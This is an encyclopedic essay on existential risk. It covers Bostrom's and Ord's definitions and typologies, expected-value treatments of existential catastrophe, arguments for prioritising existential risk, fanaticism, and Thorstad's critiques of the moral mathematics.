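# Existential risk: the concept, its definitions and its frameworks

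## What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse of civilisation with no recovery would usually count too, as would a worldwide tyranny that never ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) popularised it. Researchers use it mostly when discussing nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. They do not agree on its exact definition. The definition matters because it determines which events qualify, and many researchers think that preventing those events should come before almost everything else.

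Fear of human extinction is older than the term "existential risk". Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) dealt with extinction by nuclear war, the philosopher John Leslie surveyed threats to the species in *The End of the World* (1996), and the astronomer Martin Rees and the American judge Richard Posner published books on similar subjects in 2003 and 2004. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, nevertheless date the research field to Bostrom's paper. Earlier authors had mostly written about particular threats, and about extinction or collapse, whereas Bostrom grouped together everything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential.

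### Bostrom's two typologies

Bostrom first classifies risks by scope (how many people a risk affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). This gives six categories, and he gives examples for five of them. Existential risk is the sixth.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

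A terminal outcome either kills its victims or cripples them permanently. Bostrom counts a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people. An existential risk is the global version, one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

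The third dimension is probability, by which Bostrom means the best estimate available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but nobody was certain then, so Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk.

Bostrom then divides existential risks into four classes. In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, for instance because a terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills. In a *crunch*, people live on but never become posthuman, Bostrom's word for a condition far beyond present human limits. For example, a society that collapsed after using up the easily reached coal, oil and ores might never recover. A *shriek* is a posthuman world that achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable.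 For example, a human mind copied onto a computer might improve itself until it is far more capable than everyone else, then arrange the world to suit its own tastes. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses what was good about it. This could happen through a race to colonise space, won by whoever puts all their resources into sending out the next wave of probes.

Defining disaster in terms of posthumanity is odd unless one already considers posthumanity desirable. Beard and Torres trace its role in the classification to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced posthumanity with technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. The new classes depend on whether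 humanity reaches technological maturity and in what condition.

| Class | Does humanity reach technological maturity? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Humanity dies out first |
| Permanent stagnation | No | Civilisation collapses for good, levels off far too early, or collapses and recovers in an endless cycle |
| Flawed realization | Yes | Humanity gets only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put this right |
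| Subsequent ruination | Yes, with good prospects | Later developments ruin those prospects for good |

Bangs, crunches and shrieks correspond roughly to the first three rows. The whimpers fall into more than one row. The colonisation race is now a flawed realization, as a civilisation that starts well but is unsustainable, while conquest by aliens, a whimper in 2002, is now an example of subsequent ruination. The transhumanist element remains. A technologically mature civilisation could redesign human biology, and Bostrom says that permanently preventing this sort of change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

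An observer could in principle apply the first two rows without any view about ethics, because whether humanity died out before it reached maturity, or survived without reaching it, is a question about population and technology. Identifying a flawed realization does require such a view, because "a small part of the value" has no meaning until somebody says what is valuable. Bostrom's example is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that have no consciousness. Someone who thinks all value lies in experience would find nothing of value in that world, while someone who values knowledge for its own sake might find quite a lot. Subsequent ruination also depends on a view about value, since it begins from prospects that somebody has to judge good.

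A puzzle in the 2002 paper shows most clearly how far the value judgment can move the boundary. Suppose a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now. Then even a smooth transition to a splendid posthuman world eighty years from now would count as a shriek, because almost everyone alive today would die before it came (unless life extension or freezing saved them). Bostrom leaves the problem open. He did change his mind, or at least his wording, about extinction. In 2002 he wrote that if it were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction, including benign ones, and said that an existential catastrophe does not, by definition, have to be bad all things considered.

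"Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom defines it this way because he sees no special reason to limit what matters to one biological species. If people evolved, or altered themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, *Homo sapiens* would have ended, but perhaps nothing of value would have been lost. Ord keeps the word "humanity" but extends it to any new moral agents that humans give rise to. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. He thinks animals and other creatures also matter, but that they cannot take humans' place in working out what is best and doing it.

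Both versions have flaws. Convergence Analysis notes that if humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, it would also count as intelligent life originating on Earth, so "humanity or its descendants" is the safer phrase. Humans could also survive as a species but lose something important. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns describes a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives without science, art or complex language, but she suspects that many people would say humanity had not survived.

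### Global catastrophes, collapse, dystopia and s-risks

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover from it. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković deliberately left the threshold vague in their 2008 book on the subject. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes a passage in which they place 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage below the threshold, and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage above it. An influenza pandemic could easily exceed that threshold without changing humanity's long-term prospects.

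Some existential catastrophes would not register on this scale at all, because they need not cause early deaths or shrink the economy. Ord gives the example of a "desired dystopia", in which most people welcome the outcome. They might settle permanently on a single fundamentalist religion, or replace themselves with machines that they wrongly believe can feel.

The U.S. Code defines existential risk more narrowly, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use the term in the same way in a report for the research organisation RAND. Under this definition, a permanent world dictatorship poses no existential risk. Academics have mostly kept the broader sense. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, still gives Bostrom's 2013 wording and treats extinction risk as a separate term. Readers who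 see a probability of "existential catastrophe" therefore need to check which sense the author means.

Ord sorts the broader category by which state of affairs becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with civilisation in a terrible form. The second, unrecoverable collapse, falls under permanent stagnation in Bostrom's scheme. Bostrom thinks one might expect survivors to rebuild even after a nuclear war had brought down civilisation everywhere, so anyone who calls such a war an existential catastrophe needs to explain why they would fail. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery is even harder to bring about, because its cause must be strong enough to topple civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and it must strike again each time, whatever people have learned from the last collapse. A permanent dystopia falls under stagnation if the regime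 stops technological progress, and under flawed realization if it reaches technological maturity and squanders it.

S-risks, short for suffering risks, cut across these categories. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the amount of suffering expected in the future. An older definition required only more suffering than Earth has seen so far. It would have included a galaxy-wide utopia with so many people that minor pains such as headaches added up to more than that amount. DiGiovanni distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some large project, suffering that an agent inflicts on purpose, and suffering that no agent causes, such as that of wild animals.

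Many s-risks are also existential risks, since a future full of misery has usually lost most of its value, but the two categories do not fully overlap. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on s-risks, gives the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity fulfilling its potential, in which case an s-risk would have come true without an existential catastrophe. On a view that gives suffering enough extra weight, the same universe is a catastrophe, and so is almost any future that has not nearly abolished suffering.

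### Three definitions and their hard cases

The definition in US law, which counts only human extinction, is easy to understand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, like it for that reason and advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever the phrase will do. They object to the definition with an example in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and mass surveillance makes rebellion impossible. The regime rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe was the eruption rather than the takeover, even though nearly everything worth having was lost at the takeover. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that extinction must happen eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the definition needs at least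 the word "premature".

Definitions based on potential correctly place the catastrophe at the point when that potential is lost. Bostrom's 2013 wording covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't need to list extinction separately because it also destroys that potential; the introduction to *The Precipice* calls it just the most obvious way of doing so. Under either wording, a regime that nobody can ever escape counts as an existential catastrophe from its first day.

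But suppose there is a slight chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think both possible verdicts are awkward. To deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent the inescapable version. To affirm it becomes very strange if humanity does later get out and recover, since the loss then turns out not to have been permanent. They conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they propose that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. (Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up.)

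Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the future be worth 80 in expectation on the eve of the takeover, and let life under the regime count for 0. Suppose people then have one chance in sixteen of overthrowing it and getting back the prospects they had before. After the takeover, expected value is

(1/16 × 80) + (15/16 × 0) = 5.

The fall from 80 to 5 is a loss of about 94%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe even though escape is still possible. If the regime later eliminates the last chance of escape, expected value falls from 5 to 0. This is a second existential catastrophe in the same history, because all the remaining expected value is lost. The second loss is only 5 units, compared with 75 for the first, so the term "existential catastrophe" is a poor guide to the absolute size of a loss.

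If people escape instead, expected value jumps from 5 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". This resolves the oddity about permanence, because the takeover counts as a catastrophe and the escape as its reversal. They suggest that the origin of life was probably an earlier eucatastrophe, since it may have made the planet's expected future much more valuable.

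### Evidence of a catastrophe

The expected-value definition doesn't settle whose probabilities go into the calculation or what it takes for an event to "cause" a loss of expected value. One could try to avoid both questions by counting the value actually lost, an option Greaves finds tenable but a little strange. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across the road, and through a long chain of accidents this changes who gets born and leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Under this definition, helping the stranger would have been an existential catastrophe.

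She prefers evidential probabilities, the ones that a person's evidence supports. She illustrates a difficulty with them using a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. In fact, the regime's technology has made its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Is it an existential catastrophe when everyone else finds out?

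Suppose that before the discovery, people's evidence gives a 10% probability that the regime is permanent, and that recovery would be worth 80. The expected value is then 0.9 × 80 = 72. The usual way to take an event into account is to condition on it, which means asking how probable everything is given that the event happens. Given that people discover strong proof of permanence, the regime is almost certainly permanent, and expected value drops from 72 to nearly 0. The discovery therefore counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this result is wrong, though she allows that one could accept it. The disaster happened when the dictatorship took over, and the discovery only gave people information about it without making anything worse.

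She repairs the definition by asking what the event would bring about with everything before it held fixed, an operation called counterfactual imaging. One takes each possibility that people's evidence leaves open and adds the discovery to it. Finding proof that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the discovery does not change whether the regime lasts in any of these possibilities. Where the regime was going to fall, it still will, and the proof is misleading. The probability of permanence therefore stays at 10%, expected value stays at 72, and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

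The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, as intended, only if the description of the event includes its permanence, whether or not anyone could have known it would be permanent. On the same numbers, "a dictatorship takes over" lowers expected value from 80 to 72, which is far from a large fraction, while "a permanent dictatorship takes over" lowers it from 80 to 0.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, which offers another way to resolve the case. If the true chance of recovery was already close to zero, discovering this cannot lower it. Greaves thinks that such a definition could work, but it would have to specify which science's chances count, since physics, psychology and political science may each give a different figure. It also fits badly with Bostrom's view of the first atomic test, where the objective chance of igniting the atmosphere was zero. Evidential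 probabilities have a different drawback. If everyone has known for years that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, their present probabilities already reflect it, so assuming it again changes nothing. One reply is to judge the event by the evidence people had before it happened.

Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She includes permanence to rule out a far-fetched case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tormented people, they all die without descendants, and the world returns to normal. The loss could equal that of extinction, but the case is unlike anything researchers in the field worry about.

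The fraction is relative to what humanity would lose by going extinct immediately and painlessly, and this works only while the future is worth more than extinction. Suppose the regime in the earlier example has a value of −40 instead of 0, and extinction has a value of 0. The expected value after the takeover is then 5 − 37.5 = −32.5, so extinction would be an improvement. The formula would then count an event that changes nothing as a catastrophe, because its loss of 0 is greater than any fraction of a negative number. Greaves explicitly assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that people who deny this will need a different benchmark.

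Most definitions still use the word "potential", and Greaves considers three readings of it. If potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow has destroyed none of it, because the best future is still possible. Strictly speaking, even extinction might not destroy it, since a freak quantum fluctuation could bring everyone back. If potential is instead what humanity could expect to achieve by acting as well as it possibly can, the definition again excludes many dictatorships, which are disasters precisely because people will not act that way. The third reading avoids these problems by making potential depend on how probable the better and worse futures are, which makes it expected value. Definitions in terms of potential then coincide with the expected-value definition, and Greaves thinks it less confusing to leave the word out.

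## The case for putting existential risk first

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three possible futures, each worse than the last: (1) peace, (2) a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and (3) a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference between (1) and (2) is greater than the difference between (2) and (3). He thought most people would say it is, but he believed "that the difference between (2) and (3) is very much greater," in a passage that Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper.

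Parfit's ranking depends on what the survivors could go on to do, since counting deaths alone would reverse it. With today's population of about 8 billion, going from peace to a 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and going from 99% to 100% kills another 80 million. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and he expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole span were a single day, civilisation so far would fit into a fraction of a second. If the survivors of a 99% war recovered, humanity could still have the rest of that time, which a 100% war would rule out.

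### Why safety outweighs speed

The number of potential future lives is much larger if people can leave Earth. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers what this implies for total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing and so count an extra happy life as a gain even if the person would otherwise never have existed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives. If human minds could run on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

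Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, because a delay loses a tiny fraction of the future and an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If the galaxies stay usable for a billion years, waiting 10 million years wastes 1% of that time. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains 1% of the whole future in expectation, which is at least as much. Since galaxies last for several billion years, Bostrom estimates that this reduction would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Real policies might cause delays of years or decades, so a total utilitarian should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

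The argument assumes that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom thinks the argument still works with some discounting of the future, but it doesn't work with much. At a constant 1% a year, an endless future with a steady population is worth only about 100 times as much as the present year. Ord replies that such a rate makes sense for money but is absurd for people. It implies that an older brother's life matters more than his younger brother's, simply because it started earlier. Hardly anyone believes its other implication, that an event 10,000 years away is about 21,000 times as important as the same event 11,000 years away.

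### Maxipok and its arithmetic

In 2013 Bostrom showed that the case doesn't depend on space travel. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the total is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. Reducing existential risk by that amount is therefore worth

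10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. Bostrom then repeats the exercise for minds running on computers, with 10⁵² potential lives, a 1% chance that this figure is right, and a risk reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He says the result is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. His inputs actually multiply out to 10³⁰, though by this stage ten orders of magnitude hardly affect the argument.

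A more serious worry is that the 10¹⁶ figure describes what humanity could have if it avoided existential catastrophe for good. Removing one danger this century does not secure that future, because another may strike in the next, and the philosopher David Thorstad has built a model that takes this into account. Bostrom also infers that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter less for its own sake than for its indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative". If so, we cannot tell whether saving those lives does good overall unless we know whether it raises or lowers that risk.

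Bostrom uses these numbers to derive a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. It is meant to guide the priorities of people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, because he thinks altruism is too scarce to use on projects that mainly make the giver feel good. The rule does not rank any OK outcome above another, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Guive Assadi have criticised.

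Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. This is a huge improvement under maxipok but achieves nothing under maximin, because extinction remains the worst case with or without the treaty. Some risk will always remain, and Bostrom gives the example of a collapse of the vacuum of space, spreading towards Earth from a distant galaxy. Under maximin, people should therefore choose whatever is best on the assumption that the end is near, which Bostrom says would mean that everyone should start partying.

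### Ord's wider case

Ord thinks the future matters enormously, but he dislikes the argument from tiny chances and huge numbers. He said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020 that he "always found it a bit like a trick", comparable to a proof that zero equals one in which nobody can find the mistake. He instead offers several grounds for concern, and says a reader needs to accept only one.

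The most obvious reason to put existential risk first is that almost any realistic existential catastrophe would be terrible for the people alive at the time. Ord is moved most by the future and everything humanity might become. He also appeals to the past, borrowing Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations. Nobody, he notes, could make even a crude iron shovel without knowledge handed down from earlier generations. We cannot repay those people, but we can pass the inheritance on, and if we failed to, we would be the first of some 10,000 generations to do so. Another argument treats humanity as a single agent with virtues and vices. Mammal species typically last about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* is roughly 200,000 years old, so humanity resembles an adolescent who risks the rest of its life for the next few hours. A final reason is that Earth may be the only place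 in the universe with intelligent life.

Bostrom's 2013 paper has a similar list. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe loyalty to the human future as a shared project, and adds that extinction would frustrate a great many strong preferences.

These grounds broaden the case, but most of them do not show that existential risk should come *first*. A duty to hand on an inheritance is no stronger if 10¹⁶ people would receive it than if 10¹⁰ would, so it has to be weighed against other duties, such as relieving poverty. Bostrom accepts that the priority of existential risk varies considerably between moral theories. An argument for putting it ahead of almost everything else has to rely on either the number of people who could live in the future or a high probability of disaster soon.

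Ord also argues that we shouldn't leave the problem to our descendants, even though they will probably be richer and more capable than we are. If an existential catastrophe happens now, nobody will be able to reverse it later.

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a three-stage strategy. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It then undertakes a Long Reflection on what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards tries to achieve it. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord argued that the present period of high risk can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or fail to survive it. If the risk stayed at his estimate of one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%.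 Even a steady 1% per century leaves only a 37% chance of lasting a hundred centuries, which is why security requires the risk to stay low.

The Long Reflection comes second because people might choose badly. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might pick a future that looked ideal but turned out to be dismally flawed. While people are unsure about what is valuable, they have good reason to keep their options open and improve their judgment.

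But stopping all change would not bring security either. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If it burns just enough fuel to hover, it will crash when the fuel runs out, so it needs enough thrust to reach orbit. It is also unclear who would enforce a Long Reflection. Ord wants only irreversible steps to stop, not ordinary life, but preventing every group on Earth from taking one might require a good deal of power. Bostrom warns that a system able to monitor everyone could itself become a permanent tyranny.

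### If only existing people count

Parfit's answer relies on the value of people who will exist only if humanity survives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist have not lost anything. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers a utilitarian who counts only people alive now and people who will exist anyway. For this utilitarian, extinction is bad because of the harm to its victims. Bostrom estimated that each of the six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life. He considered this a great disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that preventing it would be very important but would not override all other concerns.

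Reducing extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 80 lives in expectation if only the 8 billion people alive today count, compared with 100 million if future people count too.

Bostrom argued that the stakes could still be astronomical for a person-affecting utilitarian, because a breakthrough against ageing might let some people now alive survive long enough to enjoy the resources of other galaxies. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. Extinction would then deprive these people of a vast amount, but so would dying of old age a decade too early, so the person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh safety against speed. On such a view, a long delay could itself be an existential catastrophe, as the puzzle in his 2002 paper showed. Bostrom added in a footnote to that paper that the world's 150,000 deaths a day would then be part of a potentially existential disaster already in progress.

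He returned to this trade-off in a paper on AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without it. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

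(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

In a second model, the risk falls while people wait. If it starts at 50% and drops by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is a little over nine years. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months. In both cases, the launch comes when the chance that it kills everyone has fallen to about 19%. Under the total utilitarian argument of 2003, by contrast, it was worth waiting 10 million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

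Bostrom does not present this as his overall view. He leaves for later work the impersonal perspective, which counts possible future generations, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He summarizes its possible practical implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the capability should be developed quickly, with perhaps a brief pause before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds it reckless to leave out the impersonal perspective. He objects that people alive now care about future generations, whereas the model counts mainly their own wellbeing, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

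His first objection is a good reply even on person-affecting terms. If existing people want humanity to continue, extinction harms them by destroying something they care about, as well as by killing them. The size of this extra harm depends on how strongly they want humanity to continue, but the preferences of 8 billion people can hardly matter as much as 10¹⁶ lives.

In a passage quoted by the newsletter Future Matters, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that someone who finds the narrower view more plausible might still be mistaken, and so should give some value to possible future lives. Suppose this person thinks there is a 1% chance that such lives count fully. Then 1% of 10¹⁶ lives is 10¹⁴, still more than 10,000 times the present population. Bostrom regards the right way to handle moral uncertainty as an open question, and a drawback of this method is that a theory that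 is very probably false can still determine the conclusion if it assigns enough value to an outcome.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. A decision rule is fanatical if it ranks some tiny chance of a large enough good above any certain good, however great. Maximising expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a magical reward. Suppose Pascal puts the chance that the stranger will keep his promise at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). If the stranger promises 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life, the offer is worth 1,000 days in expectation, and Pascal should hand over the wallet to maximise expected value. If Pascal doubts the larger promise more, the stranger can promise even more.

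In an essay summarised by Future Matters, Gregory Lewis denies that the case for reducing existential risk works like this. Societies already act on probabilities as low as one in a million, for example in aviation safety and asteroid defence. Richard Yetter Chappell replied that even smaller probabilities should count if the evidence for them is robust, as it is for the chance of casting the deciding vote in a very large election.

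Lewis's defence covers a government programme that might cut existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point. It does not cover Bostrom's example, where the reduction is 10⁻⁸, a hundred times smaller than one in a million. Chappell's addition doesn't clearly cover that example either. Voters can estimate their chance of deciding an election from past results and polls, but nobody has comparable data on how much a donation reduces the risk of extinction.

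Ignoring every probability below some threshold also causes problems. If a million donors could each reduce the risk by 10⁻⁸, and each dismissed this as too small to matter, together they would turn down a reduction of a full percentage point. A rule against ever preferring a tiny chance of a huge payoff to a smaller certain one also conflicts with trades that seem attractive. Most people would give up a guarantee of saving a million lives for a 99.9% chance of saving ten million. A further trade, for ten times the prize at 99.9% of the previous chance, looks just as good. But after 20,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. Anyone who wants to avoid that outcome must refuse at least one trade, even though each one lowers the probability only slightly for ten times as much value.

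Bostrom concedes in a note that extremely small chances raise important unresolved problems for theories that add up value. His most extreme calculation, which considers reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, faces these problems. But the argument does not depend on such small chances. A large programme that could plausibly reduce existential risk by one percentage point would save 10¹⁴ lives in expectation on the Earth-only figures, and few people regard a 1% chance as negligible.

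### The case without longtermism

Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future matter greatly, or most, in today's most important decisions. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that people can support the same causes as longtermists without holding this view, if they believe the risks are substantial and threaten the present generation. Counting only people alive today, reducing the risk of imminent extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation.

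Whether this puts existential risk first depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk, as well as on how high the risk is. Suppose the best health charities save a life for $5,000. Saving 80 million lives that way, about 1% of the world's population, would cost $400 billion. Someone who counts only present people should therefore prefer to spend the $400 billion on existential risk if it would reduce the risk by more than one percentage point. Eli Lifland, whose estimates Future Matters also reports, thinks that work on existential risk is not clearly more cost-effective than global health by this standard.

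Ignoring the long term also changes which catastrophes matter most. Parfit's ranking reverses, because the 99% war is now almost as bad as extinction. A refuge that let a few thousand people survive and rebuild would have little value, and a permanent dystopia that began gently, long after everyone now alive had died, would hardly count. Yglesias's argument therefore works best for dangers that could kill billions soon, and it gives much less support to protecting humanity's recovery or preventing lock-in.

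Governments have taken up both kinds of argument. The British report *Future Proof* (2021), by Ord and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, used the experience of COVID-19 to argue that the country was badly prepared for extreme risks, including engineered pandemics and AI, and called for stronger risk management in government. The UK published a Resilience Framework in December 2022 and created the post of Head of Resilience. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appealed more directly to duties towards future generations in *Our Common Agenda* (2021), which also called for better preparation for global risks. It led to the Summit of the Future in September 2024, where member states adopted a Pact for the Future, which warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", and a Declaration on Future Generations, neither of which is legally binding.

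## Objections to the priority and to the framework

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity survives for a billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that this is ten million centuries, each with its own risk. To have even one chance in a hundred million of surviving them all, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who prioritize existential risk think the risk this century is 15 to 20%. Thorstad calls Bostrom's calculation misleading rather than false, because it describes a cut in the total risk over the whole billion years, and people alive today have little control over most of that time.

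### What a safer century is worth

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) works out what people gain by lowering the risk in their own century only. His Simple Model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value *v*, that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that nothing of value comes after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

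V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1 − f)r, and later centuries stay as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards. The gain is therefore

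fr × v/r = fv.

A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth a tenth of v, the value of one century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. A higher risk leaves more to prevent but also makes the expected future shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth no more than v. If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, a higher risk makes it less valuable. One point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2%, but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

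Bostrom's Earth-only figures give v = 10⁹ lives per century. If the risk is 20% in every century, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves an expected 10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹ = 50 lives. Bostrom's estimate is 100 million.

Thorstad's argument is still compatible with spending a lot on safety. A programme that cut this century's risk by a tenth would be worth as much as ten years of life for everyone on Earth. Thorstad accepts that such work could be quite valuable, but denies that it must be astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty.

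One might object that future centuries will be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad recalculates the value of a 10% cut in existential risk, assuming that the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, or to the square or cube of that number. Value would grow roughly with the cube if humanity settled space in every direction at a fixed speed.

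| Growth in the value of a century | 20% risk per century | 0.2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | about 75,000,000v |

Growth raises every figure, but it raises the optimists' figures far more, because they expect humanity to last long enough to benefit. Assuming that we can lower the risk in all future centuries at once does not help the pessimists much either. Without growth, permanently cutting a 20% risk per century by 10%, to 18%, is worth five-ninths of v, and permanently cutting it by 90%, to 2%, is worth 45v.

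### The time of perils

A better answer for pessimists is that the risk will not stay high. According to the time of perils hypothesis, often traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. On this view, if humanity survives this period, the risk will become very low.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in each of the next two centuries and lower after that, and people cut the first century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. The chance of surviving both centuries rises from 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% to 0.82 × 0.8 = 65.6%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. If the later risk is 1% per century, the safe period is worth 99v, where v is the value of one century, and the cut is worth about 1.6v. If the later risk is 0.01%, the safe period is worth 9,999v and the cut about 160v. If the value of each century also grows, the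 cut could be worth astronomically more. But the dangerous period has to be short. If it lasts twenty centuries, the 160v shrinks to about 3v, because humanity will probably die out before it reaches safety.

The fall from 20% to 0.01% is a factor of 2,000, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect it. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would happen. One virtue Ord hopes humanity will acquire is unity. A country with 5% of the world's people might ignore the other 95% when it decides how much to spend on safety. Uniting all countries would make the stakes at most twenty times larger for such a country, far less than 2,000 times.

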